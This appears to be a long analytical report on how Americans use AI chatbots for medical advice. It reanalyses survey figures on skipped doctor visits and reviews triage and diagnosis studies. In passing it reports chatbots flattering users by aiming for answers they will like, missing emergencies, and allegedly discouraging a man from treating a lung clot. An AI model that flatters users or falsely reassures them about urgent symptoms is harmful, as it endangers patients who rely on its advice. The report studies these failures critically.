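Gallup's 73% and 16% can't show whether Americans use AI instead of doctors, because they don't show how many people belong to both groups. If two groups make up shares a and b of all adults, their overlap must lie between these limits:

smallest overlap = a + b − 1, or zero if that is negative

largest overlap = a or b, whichever is smaller

If 73% of Americans turn to their own doctor and 16% use AI for medical advice, the share who do both could be anywhere from zero to 16%, so anywhere from none to all of the AI users could also turn to their own doctor.

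Gallup's four groups narrow the possible range of overlap between AI use and doctor use. At least 13% of Self-Navigators, or 3.25% of adults, use both. AI users outside that group make up 6.25% of adults. If they are all in the Health Media group, at least 1.75% of adults are in that group and use both, because only about 4.5% of adults are in it and have no regular doctor. The total overlap is then at least 5% of adults, or about three in ten AI users, and could still include all AI users.

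A cross-tabulation would give the actual number. It would show what share of AI users name their own doctor and what share of other adults do. Here are two invented results that both fit Gallup's totals:

| Adults who use both | AI users who name their own doctor | Other adults who name their own doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 75% | 73% |
| 8% | 50% | 77% |

Gallup has the data to make this table but doesn't include it in the text of its report. A result like the bottom row's would look like replacement, but it could also arise because AI users are younger and younger people are less likely to have a regular doctor. Replacement would still be possible with a result like the top row's, since people who still see a doctor may go less often than before.

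Swenson and Sanders write that AI doesn't seem to have stopped people from seeking professional care, citing KFF's finding that about eight in ten adults consulted a health professional in the past year and about three in ten consulted AI. That may be true, but two totals from the same year can't show it, because the share who consulted a professional might have been higher without chatbots.

### The 14% who skipped a visit

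West Health and Gallup asked people directly whether, at any time in the past 30 days, they did not see a provider they "otherwise would have seen" because of what AI told them (*Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*). Fourteen percent of recent users said yes.

West Health adds that 84% "still saw a healthcare provider," but the question probably doesn't support this. Respondents could answer only yes or no, so the 84% are almost certainly the people who said no. Someone who had no reason to see a doctor that month would also have said no. In KFF's poll, 80% of adults had sought health information or advice from a professional over a whole year, so 84% seeing one within 30 days would be surprisingly high.

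Some news reports also applied the percentage to the wrong group. Fox 29's *AI shaping our health care decisions* (2026) reports that 14% of "the people who were polled" skipped visits. That would be 37 million adults, but the next sentence puts the estimate at 14 million.

### Where the 14 million comes from

The 14 million can't be 14% of the 66 million adults in West Health's 25%, because that would be about 9 million. Neither the report by Raynes and Maese nor West Health's press release includes a correction or explains the calculation.

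The most likely explanation is that the 14% is a share of a group larger than a quarter of the sample, which would be about 1,400 people. West Health-Gallup's database lists 2,407 answers to the question about skipped visits, or 43% of the 5,660 people surveyed. West Health-Gallup's *Helpfulness of AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* lists 2,397 answers to another question about the past month. However, these counts are unweighted, so AI users might have been overrepresented among the respondents.

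Weighted percentages point the same way. West Health-Gallup's *Have ever used AI to gather health-related information about* gives the share of respondents who asked AI about each subject in the past 30 days, apparently counting everyone in the survey. Raynes and Maese and West Health give the same results as shares of recent users. Dividing one by the other gives the size of the group:

| Subject | Share of all respondents | Share of recent users | Implied share of adults who are recent users |
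|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition or exercise | 24% | 59% | 41% |
| Physical symptoms | 23% | 58% | 40% |
| Medication side effects | 18% | 46% | 39% |
| Interpreting medical information | 18% | 44% | 41% |
| Diagnosis or medical condition | 15% | 38% | 39% |
| Mental health or emotional concerns | 10% | 24% | 42% |

All six results are close to 40%, or about 106 million adults. Fourteen percent of that is 14.8 million, which is close to the published estimate of 14 million, allowing for rounding. The survey therefore probably did find 14 million, and the mistake is to read that figure as a share of the 66 million.

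It is less clear why the survey produced both 25% and 40%. Perhaps a quarter of adults said yes to a general question about healthcare information, while more said yes to at least one subject on the list. Some users may also not think of exercise tips from a watch as healthcare information. In West Health-Gallup's *Types of AI tools used for health-related information (last 30 days)*, 17% of recent users named a wearable device with AI features and 8% named a nutrition or fitness app.

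A base of 40% also raises the estimated share of adults who asked AI about symptoms within a month from 15% to 23%. That is higher than the 18% YouGov found over three months, so the symptom surveys no longer show use rising steadily with the length of the period covered. The estimated share of adults who used conversational chatbots becomes about 24% (61% of 40%), so leaving out search summaries no longer explains why Gallup's figure was only 16%.

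Even with the right base, the estimate of 14 million people is imprecise. The 14% has a margin of error of about 2.2 points, based on 2,407 answers and the survey's design effect of 2.6, so the range is roughly 12 million to 17 million.

### Who follows up with a professional

In KFF's survey, 58% of people who had used AI for physical health in the past year later saw a doctor or other provider, and 42% of those who had used it for mental health followed up with a mental health professional. This means that about 12% of all adults used AI for physical health and didn't follow up (42% of the 29% who used it), and about 9% used it for mental health and didn't follow up (58% of the 16% who used it).

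Among all adults under 30, 21% had used AI for physical health and not followed up, about twice the share of older adults. Young people's greater use of AI explains only part of the gap. KFF found that 36% of adults under 30 had used AI for physical health, so about 58% of these young users didn't follow up (21 / 36), compared with 42% of users of all ages. For mental health, about 57% of young users didn't follow up (16 / 28), almost the same share as among all users, so the age gap there exists mainly because more young people use AI.

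KFF's figures don't show how many doctor's visits chatbots replaced. Someone who asks how much protein to eat doesn't need to follow up with a doctor, and someone who asks about a lab result may have just seen one. A visit months later may also have been unrelated to the chatbot. West Health's question comes closer to measuring replacement because it asks people about visits they would otherwise have made, but their answers are partly guesswork.

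### Why a skipped visit is hard to interpret

Skipping a doctor's visit can cause harm, save money or do neither. If a person with chest pain stays home because a chatbot called it heartburn, the delay could be fatal. Someone who stays home with a cold has probably avoided paying for a visit that would have changed nothing.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), patients with urgent care appointments first talked to AMIE, a diagnostic chatbot from Google. Two of them then missed their appointments, including one whose symptoms had already gone away. A survey could count that patient's missed visit as one replaced by AI, even though the patient might have canceled anyway.

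People are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done. Some who planned to call a doctor would never have got around to it, and others would have searched Google and stayed home. Once the symptom has passed, they can easily believe the chatbot saved them a visit. But if a chatbot tells people a symptom is harmless before they have thought of seeing a doctor, they may say the advice didn't prevent a visit when it did.

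Users often say they are unsure about these effects when a survey gives them that option. In West Health-Gallup's *Outcomes of using AI for healthcare information*, 19% said AI had helped them avoid an unnecessary test or procedure, and 17% weren't sure. 22% said it had helped them catch a health problem earlier, and 19% weren't sure. The question about skipped visits didn't include "not sure" as an answer.

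That question also leaves out visits that AI prompted. If 14% of users skip a visit and another 14% make an extra one, the number of visits may not change. *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a survey in Saudi Arabia, found the two effects about equal. Of its participants, 22.3% had postponed a visit because AI reassured them, and 25.3% had sought care because AI recommended it. But in a survey by the insurance marketplace eHealth, respondents were more likely to forgo care than to pursue it after asking AI, according to EMARKETER's *Consumers are letting chatbot advice decide whether they seek care*.

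### Preparation, stopgap or delay

Most of the survey evidence fits the view that people use AI to get more out of seeing a doctor. West Health found that 46% of people who had used AI for healthcare information felt more confident talking to a provider as a result. Bobby Mukkamala, president of the American Medical Association, told Swenson and Sanders that patients who have used AI arrive with better questions.

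An experiment points in the same direction. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 US adults through Google's health app. The researchers randomly assigned participants to an ordinary chatbot or to one of two versions designed for visit preparation. People who used the specialized versions were more likely to say they felt prepared and confident about what to ask. But they answered right after the conversation, before any visit, and every group used a chatbot. The trial therefore can't show whether using AI, compared with not using it, improves visits or makes people more likely to go.

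Using AI specifically to prepare for a visit is also less common than West Health's headline figure suggests. Fifty-nine percent of recent users said one reason they used AI was to do research before a visit, but only 9% of all respondents, or about 23% of recent users, had asked it for help preparing for one. Some of the 59% may have been deciding whether to go at all.

A chatbot doesn't replace a doctor's visit for people who can't get or afford one. *Health-Related Generative AI Use Alongside and Beyond Professional Care* (Kim, Parkhouse and Leung, 2026) analyzed 291 Reddit posts by people who had used AI for a health problem of their own or of a relative they cared for. One person wanted reassurance during a six-week wait for a specialist. Another left an emergency room with no idea what to do next and used ChatGPT to understand the tests. In these cases, it is fair to compare a chatbot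 with no help at all. Chatbots can also lead people to care. One user found an earlier appointment through ChatGPT instead of waiting six months.

Advice to see a doctor is of little use to someone who can't or won't act on it. One Reddit user hesitated to go to the emergency room, as ChatGPT had recommended, because they were worried about workers' compensation. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier Reddit study in which people more often linked AI to seeking or continuing care than to replacing it. Reddit posts can show how these situations arise but not how common they are, since people choose which experiences to write about.

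AI could cause harmful delays even if most users still seek care. With more than 100 million recent users, even a rare mistake could affect many people, and a few hours can matter in an emergency. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) reports that a Florida man who had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, sued OpenAI in July. He alleges that ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from getting treatment and nearly killed him. One allegation can't establish how often this happens, but it shows how a delay could be dangerous. How often delays are dangerous depends on how well chatbots recognize emergencies.

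These three accounts can all be true of different people, or of the same person at different times. The surveys suggest that people most often use chatbots to prepare for doctor visits. They also show that some people skip visits, but not how many of those visits would have made a difference.

### What medical records show

Most studies of how AI affects doctor visits still rely on what people remember. *Generative AI use before medical visits* surveyed social media users in Poland. Of those who used AI for health, 59% said they had done so before a medical visit, but the survey didn't confirm that the visits took place.

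*Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026) compares users and non-users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, among people with chronic conditions. The two groups were about equally likely to report seeing a primary care doctor, specialist or therapist in the past six months. But 9.5% of active users reported two or more urgent care visits, compared with 23.3% of non-users. Ash may not have caused this difference, because people chose whether to use it, and those who kept using it may have been healthier or better organized to begin with.

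Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, avoided both problems with a randomized trial that used medical records. In June 2025, a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, began offering a chatbot to half the patients who booked online with certain doctors. The researchers randomized 12,498 appointments over about a month and compared what happened next in the two groups.

The chatbot didn't reduce visits. Patients completed 5,828 in the group with access and 5,838 in the group without. From October to December, the two groups were also about equally likely to see a doctor at the hospital again.

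The trial could have failed to detect a modest effect on attendance, because patients in the group with access used the chatbot before only 17% of their visits. Patients missed 6.6% of appointments, so with about 6,250 appointments in each group, the margin of error for the difference is roughly 0.9 percentage points. A 5-point increase in missed appointments among chatbot users would raise the whole group's rate by only about 0.9 points (0.17 × 5). A large effect among users is therefore unlikely, but the trial can't rule out one of a few points.

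Chatbot access did change what happened during the visits. The share that ended with a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, while the share with a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points, from about 23%. Dividing by the 17% who used the chatbot gives an estimated fall of about 27 points and rise of about 16 points among users. The advice in the conversation logs may explain both changes, since the chatbot usually attached warnings when it mentioned drugs but recommended tests without any caution 94.5% of the time. So a chatbot can take over part of a doctor's influence even when the patient still sees the doctor.

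These results may not carry over to the United States. Patients at the hospital book specialists directly, and the average consultation lasts nine minutes. More importantly, Chen and colleagues studied only people who had already made an appointment. The argument about replacement is mostly about people who ask a chatbot about something like a rash and never book, and the trial would not include them.

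Hutnyan (2026) writes in *Patient use of AI chatbots* that researchers know "next to nothing" about the effects of patients using general-purpose chatbots on their own.

### A study that could settle it

A better trial would enroll people before they decide whether to book a doctor's appointment. An insurer could randomly choose some of its members, offer them a free health chatbot and encourage them to use it, then compare their medical claims with those of other members over the next year. The claims would show visits to doctors, urgent care and emergency rooms even if people forgot them.

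About half of American adults already use chatbots, and researchers can't stop the comparison group from doing so. The trial would therefore measure the effect of the extra use that the offer creates. Suppose the offer raises chatbot use by 20 percentage points, and using a chatbot lowers the chance of seeing a doctor within six months by 5 points. The difference between the whole groups would then be just 1 point (0.20 × 5). The number of people needed in each group is:

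n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here p is the share who see a doctor, d is the difference to detect, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting it. If p is 0.60 and d is 0.01, each group needs about 38,000 people. That is far more than any of the surveys included, but a large insurer could run a trial that size.

The researchers would also have to compare emergency admissions, how advanced serious illnesses were at diagnosis, and deaths, because counting visits would still not distinguish harmful delays from visits that people sensibly skipped. They could ask some participants what they planned to do right before those participants opened the chatbot, instead of relying on their memory a month later. Uninsured people don't appear in insurance claims, so a similar trial would have to recruit them through community clinics and hospitals. It would probably miss some of the people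 who get no care at all, for whom a chatbot may make the most difference.

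## Testing whether the advice is right

Skipping a doctor's visit because of a chatbot does no harm if the chatbot's advice was right. Surveys can't measure how often the advice is right, because most users have no way to check it.

### Why satisfied users can still be wrong

Most people who use AI for health like the answers. KFF found that 92% of those who had used it for physical health in the past year were at least somewhat satisfied, though only 19% were very satisfied. Among those who had used it for mental health, the figures were 85% and 27%. In Yam's survey, 47% of people who use chatbots for health called the information extremely or very helpful, and another 48% called it somewhat helpful.

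Trust varies more from survey to survey. Raynes and Maese report that in the West Health survey, 33% of recent users trust AI health information, 34% distrust it and 33% do neither. Only 4% strongly trust its accuracy. In KFF's survey, 69% of people who used AI for physical health information trust it "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information. Many people who chose the middle answer in the West Health survey would probably have told KFF "a fair amount."

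People can be satisfied with bad advice. Most minor illnesses clear up whatever the patient does, so a chatbot that told 1,000 people with headaches to rest would please nearly all of them, even if one had a bleed in the brain. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users. Monica Agrawal, a Duke University researcher quoted in PhillyVoice's *The new 'Dr. Google'* (2026), says the chatbots' objective is "to provide an answer the user will like."

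In the Oxford-led study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues randomly assigned people to use a chatbot or any other source they liked. Those who used GPT-4o were more likely than the comparison group to say they would recommend chatbots for medical questions, but they were worse at naming a condition that could explain the symptoms.

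Raynes and Maese also report that 11% of recent users say AI gave them advice they believed was unsafe. This is a share of users, not answers. If each user had asked ten questions, and every answer had the same independent chance of seeming unsafe, a chance of about 1.2% per answer would produce the 11% figure. The true rate of unsafe answers could be higher or lower, because some users may have objected to sound advice and others may have missed false reassurance, the most dangerous kind of error.

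### Five kinds of test

Researchers can test medical advice more directly, and each method leaves something out:

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A model answers exam questions | Whether it can apply medical knowledge | Vague or incomplete descriptions |
| A model answers patients' questions and doctors judge the replies | Whether the replies are accurate and safe | What people do with them |
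| A model works through a simulated case | Whether it gathers the right facts | Patients who forget or misunderstand things |
| An ordinary person uses a model | Whether people reach better decisions | Real illness, if the participants are acting |
| Researchers follow real patients | Whether their health improves | Rare harms, unless the study is very large |

Models do best on exams, where each question includes every relevant fact in medical language and lists the correct answer among the choices. Bean and colleagues gave three models 236 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, all about the conditions in their experiment. The models mostly beat the 60% pass mark. But in several cases where a model scored above 80% on the questions, fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

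Open-ended cases can produce much lower scores. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a study in JAMA Network Open that gave 2025 versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok 29 cases based on the professional Merck Manual. The models tended to reach conclusions too early and were wrong 80% of the time. Bean and colleagues found that older models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but counted an answer as correct if it included any condition on a list compiled by four doctors. The scoring rules probably explain much of the difference.

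### Benchmarks that use realistic conversations

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, comes closer to everyday use. According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), it contains 5,000 conversations between a model and a member of the public or a health professional. The model being tested writes the next reply, and a second model checks it against criteria that doctors wrote for that conversation. A criterion might be that the reply tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance. The Decoder reports that the benchmark has 48,000 criteria, and that the grading model, GPT-4.1, agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another.

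A later version, HealthBench Professional, has 525 conversations that doctors wrote while testing a chatbot for clinicians. About a third of them are deliberate attempts to make the model fail. The Decoder gives these scores:

| Who wrote the replies | Score | Difference from doctors (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 43.7 | – |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | +15.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | +4.4 |
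| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | +0.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 | −7.6 |

A reply can lose points for leaving out something useful, so a score of 48.1 doesn't mean that 52% of the replies were wrong. Doctors may also lose points for being brief. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* notes that longer replies tend to meet more criteria, which is why HealthBench Professional also defines a score that adjusts for length. The same report says OpenAI used GPT-5.4 as the grader, so that model graded its own replies as well as all the others.

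The benchmarks are more useful for comparing successive models. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant, released to free users in May 2026, performs about as well on health questions as its most advanced models of the time. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says* reports that the rate of incorrect health statements fell by 71% in two months. That is a relative change, so it could mean a fall from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%, which would matter very differently to patients.

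### When doctors judge the answers

Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT*, presented in June 2026, reports that 76.2% of chatbot answers were accurate, as judged by nine doctors. The 212 prompts came from 34 students and staff members, who could choose among GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3. The answers were best on obstetrics, gynecology, and ear, nose and throat problems, and worst on internal medicine, neurology and dermatology.

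Those models were already old by then, and the prompts weren't a sample of ordinary questions. The participants were competing for prizes, most of which were for the most accurate answers, but one was for the answer most likely to cause harm. Penn State also says the error rate was roughly double that of human physicians, but it doesn't describe any doctors answering the same prompts.

An audit in BMJ Open found worse results. Researchers asked five chatbots ten questions in each of five categories, including cancer, vaccines and nutrition, and about half of the 250 answers were poor, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. But the researchers worded their questions to push the chatbots toward misleading answers, so the audit probably overstates the errors an ordinary user would see, as The New Daily (2026) points out.

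The researchers tested free versions of the chatbots from February 2025. An April 2026 PhillyVoice article appears to be describing this audit when it mentions a study published "in February," which makes the results look a year newer than they are.

Tests of newer models are more encouraging. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues put 150 questions about breathing and lung problems to three chatbots (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*). Two lung specialists judged the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They also judged triage, which is deciding how urgently a person needs care and where to get it. Advice that isn't urgent enough is called under-triage.

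| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 88% | 81% | 74% |
| Answers with a major safety error | 3% | 6% | 10% |
| Under-triage, all questions | 5% | 9% | 13% |
| Under-triage, emergencies only | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| Consistent advice when asked again | 94% | 89% | 85% |

A third of the questions described emergencies, which is surely a far higher share than in everyday use. If one real question in 100 were an emergency, an under-triage rate of 8% would mean eight missed emergencies in every 10,000 questions. The 8% is uncertain because it is based on four answers out of 50, and the range allowing for chance is about 3% to 19%.

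### The test of ChatGPT Health

The most widely reported triage test of 2026 found a much higher rate of missed emergencies. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Health within weeks of its January launch. They wrote 60 patient descriptions and varied each in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a friend who played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department now.

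Of ChatGPT Health's 64 answers about clear emergencies, 33 (52%) were not urgent enough. For problems that needed no medical care, 65% of its answers advised seeing a doctor. It did best on problems between these extremes, with 93% of answers correct for problems that could wait weeks and 77% for those that needed a doctor within a day or two.

The 52% error rate rests on four descriptions of two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. All 64 answers came from these four descriptions and variations on them, so they are weak evidence about other emergencies. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 answers. Adding these to the original 64 would lower the rate to 17% (33 / 192).

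In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Ramaswamy says ChatGPT Health did well in textbook emergencies but struggled where the danger was less obvious. The press mostly reported the 52% more broadly than the study supports, as if it applied to emergencies in general. Gizmodo, for example, said that "most of the time" ChatGPT Health wouldn't tell someone with a real emergency to go to the emergency room.

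The test's format is a reason to doubt the 52%, because the researchers allowed only one message, told the chatbot not to ask questions and required a single letter as its recommendation. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026) is a weaker defense, because people with urgent symptoms will ask it anyway.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much those rules matter. They gave the same 60 descriptions to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not to ChatGPT Health itself. For the four emergency descriptions, the error rate depended heavily on the format:

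| Format | Under-triage |
|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt | 17% |
| Original wording, answer in ordinary prose | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it, answer in ordinary prose | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it, answer in one letter | 21% |

The graders classified every error in the third row as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. But many of these replies told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a blood test was high or the symptoms got worse. The graders had to reduce this advice to one letter. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma description, the effect was the opposite. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 prose answers and in none of 25 one-letter answers.

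Doctors also disagree about the right answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care in the cases ChatGPT Health got wrong. But the doctor who checked a sample of answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues thought a visit within 24 to 48 hours was appropriate for the asthma patient. Only one doctor judged a small number of answers, so the question remains open.

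The criticism doesn't explain another finding, about suicide warnings. Ramaswamy and colleagues described a patient with suicidal thoughts who had considered a specific method. ChatGPT Health showed a crisis line banner in all 16 versions of the case without lab results, but in none of the 16 with normal lab results, which were irrelevant to the danger. No grader had to interpret these answers, because the banner either appeared or didn't.

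A single message is therefore a poor test of a conversation, but this doesn't show that longer conversations work better. In the replication, 60% of the prose answers depended on something the patient still had to check or report. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose giving each chatbot the same prepared answers to its follow-up questions before judging its final advice.

### Simulated cases

Some researchers already have AI interview simulated patients so that it can ask for information. In *MentalHospital* (2026), 12 language models, eight experts and 14 medical trainees assessed simulated psychiatric patients. On objective measures of competence, the experts scored 37 percentage points higher than the strongest medical model, and the trainees scored 27 points higher. Yet the best models outscored the experts on the suitability of their treatment suggestions and on expressed empathy, so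 a patient could easily mistake a model's sympathetic manner for a competent assessment.

Testing with an AI model in place of the patient is cheaper, but it can give the wrong answer. When Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the human participants did. Scenarios that were hard for the simulated patients weren't reliably hard for people.

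### What happens when people use the chatbot

Bean and colleagues ran their main experiment from August to October 2024 with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man with a sudden, severe headache. Each participant played the patient in up to two of them, then named the conditions that might be responsible and chose what to do on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was usually a search engine or a trusted health website.

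The people with chatbots did far worse than the chatbots did alone:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 95% | 99% | 91% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a person | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Person named one in the final answer | At most 34.5% | At most 34.5% | At most 34.5% |

The comparison group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than the chatbot groups, which implies that a little under half of the comparison group named one. The chatbot groups chose the right course of action at most 44.2% of the time, no better than the comparison group. The models alone averaged 56.3% on this task.

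On average, the chatbots named a relevant condition about 26 percentage points less often in conversation than when given the full scenario. People's final answers included one at least 34 points less often than the conversations did, so the larger loss came after the chatbot had already mentioned a correct possibility. The chatbots suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 39% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

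The researchers also read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out important information. The chatbots made mistakes too. In one conversation, a chatbot gave a British participant part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

A chatbot's confidence is a poor guide to which answers to accept. One participant explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident," but in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 96% of cases, including all 23 in which they underestimated an emergency.

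The participants were acting out written scenarios, so the experiment may not reflect how sick people behave. Someone with real stomach pain doesn't have to remember where it hurts, but may be frightened or confused. The comparison group often relied on the website of Britain's National Health Service, so Americans searching the web might do less well. Even with these differences, it isn't safe to assume that people using a chatbot at home do as well as the model does alone.

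### How one missing symptom changes the answer

Two participants in Bean and colleagues' experiment asked GPT-4o about the same scenario, a bleed on the surface of the brain called a subarachnoid hemorrhage. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had started suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

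A calculation with invented numbers shows why the missing detail matters. Suppose 5% of people with the three shared symptoms have a bleed, and that the headache starts suddenly in 90% of people with a bleed and 10% of the others. The chance of a bleed then depends on what the chatbot knows:

Sudden start: (0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.32, or 32%

Start not mentioned: 5%

Gradual start: (0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.006, or 0.6%

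If the patient doesn't mention that the headache started suddenly, the estimate falls from 32% to 5%. If the chatbot takes that silence to mean that the headache came on gradually, the estimate falls below 1%. The patient may not know that the sudden start matters, but a doctor would ask how the headache began.

The advice to rest was wrong even with the information GPT-4o had. A severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also be a sign of meningitis, another emergency. A 5% chance of a bleed would be reason enough to get urgent care. The missing symptom may not be the whole explanation, because chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, and one pair of conversations isn't enough to separate the two causes.

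### Letting the chatbot lead the interview

A large Google study suggests that chatbots do better when they ask the questions. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) recruited 13,917 people through the Fitbit app and randomly assigned them to one of five versions of an AI system. Participants described their own symptoms between June 2025 and April 2026. One version was Gemini 2.0 Flash with little more than an instruction to stay on health topics, so the user decided what to mention. The other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible causes.

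The four interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average. It made no clear difference whether they asked the standard questions doctors learn in training or chose their own. An answer counted as correct if the diagnosis a participant later reported was among the system's top five suggestions.

For 517 participants, doctors also read the conversations and wrote their own lists. Other doctors then compared the lists without knowing who had written them. They ranked the AI's list first in more than half the cases, compared with the third expected by chance, and found it more accurate than the doctors' lists. But the doctors who wrote those lists couldn't ask questions or examine anyone, so the study doesn't show that the AI would beat a doctor in an ordinary appointment.

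Only 1,228 participants, or 9%, reported a diagnosis from a health care provider. The accuracy figures cover these people and leave out everyone who recovered without seeing a provider. Participants may also have misreported what their doctors said. Still, they had real symptoms, unlike the participants in the Oxford-led experiment.

The interviews address missing information, the first problem that Bean and colleagues found. They may not solve the second, because Breda and colleagues judged the AI's list but didn't test whether participants drew the right conclusion from it.

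### Old models in new headlines

Much of the evidence that reached the public in 2026 came from models that were already out of date:

| Study | Models tested | Testing | Results reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | Aug.–Oct. 2024 | 2026 |
| BMJ Open audit, via CIDRAP | Free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok | Feb. 2025 | By April 2026 |
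| JAMA Network Open study, via The Philadelphia Inquirer | Versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok | Jan.–Dec. 2025 | April 2026 |
| Penn State | GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 | Not given | June 2026 |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health | Early 2026 | Feb. 2026 |
| Xiao and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 | July 2026 | Nov. 2026 |

Newer models make fewer errors, so the older studies probably overstate how often a chatbot's own answer is wrong today. It is less clear how much this improvement helps users. In the Oxford-led experiment, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but at most 34.5% of people, about half that share, named one in the end. If a chatbot always mentioned the right condition and people still named it only half the time, about 50% would end up with the right answer, hardly more than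 in the comparison group.

A better chatbot could change that by explaining which possibility matters most and repeating what to do about it. Bean and colleagues would have to rerun their experiment with 2026 models to find out whether this is enough.

### Harms, benefits and the missing rate

A correct diagnosis matters to a patient only if it leads to better health, and neither of the two largest trials with real patients measured whether health improved. Breda and colleagues compared diagnoses. Chen and colleagues recorded what doctors did in a Chinese hospital, and found fewer prescriptions and more tests among patients offered a chatbot. Fewer prescriptions could mean that patients avoided unnecessary drugs or that they went without drugs they needed.

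Individual cases show that both serious harm and real benefit are plausible. The Florida man who sued OpenAI says ChatGPT's advice kept him from getting treatment for a blood clot in his lung. Bean and colleagues cite a 2023 news story in which ChatGPT explained a child's chronic pain after 17 doctors had failed to. The lawsuit is one side's account, and the child's case became news because it was so unusual.

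Cases like these can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many similar ones go unreported. Suppose the public knows of 100 serious harms from a billion health conversations. The rate is one in 10 million if those are the only serious harms, but one in 10,000 if only one in 1,000 becomes public. Reports of benefit have the same problem, and with both harms and benefits it is often unclear what would have happened without the chatbot.

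The experiments don't show how often chatbots harm or help people either, because Xiao and colleagues deliberately included many emergencies, and Breda and colleagues studied volunteers who used a Google app. Researchers would need a random sample of real health conversations and a record of what happened to each person afterward. Some ChatGPT Health users connect their medical records, so OpenAI may be able to study the conversations and outcomes of those who agree to take part. But people who connect their records probably have better access to care than those who ask a chatbot because they have no doctor.

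## Checking what protects the people who ask

Even when a chatbot's answer is right, the user has told a technology company about their health to get it. In KFF's survey, 13% of adults said they had uploaded test results, doctors' notes or similar information, which corresponds to about 34 million people. The share was 19% among adults under 30. More people have surely disclosed something sensitive, since a person can type out a diagnosis or mention a pregnancy without uploading anything.

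Most adults (77%) are very or somewhat concerned about the privacy of medical information in AI tools. So are 65% of those who have entered their own information, though only a quarter are very concerned. So about 8% of all adults (0.13 × 0.65) have shared medical information with an AI tool and are concerned about its privacy. Yam found that 29% of people who use chatbots for health are extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot, 42% are somewhat comfortable, and 26% are not too or not at all comfortable.

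How far this unease is justified depends on what happens to the information after someone shares it.

### Where a lab result goes

When a hospital posts a potassium result in its online portal, for example, the patient can upload a screenshot of it to an ordinary ChatGPT conversation. The patient can also link the portal to Health in ChatGPT, a feature OpenAI began offering to US adults in July 2026.

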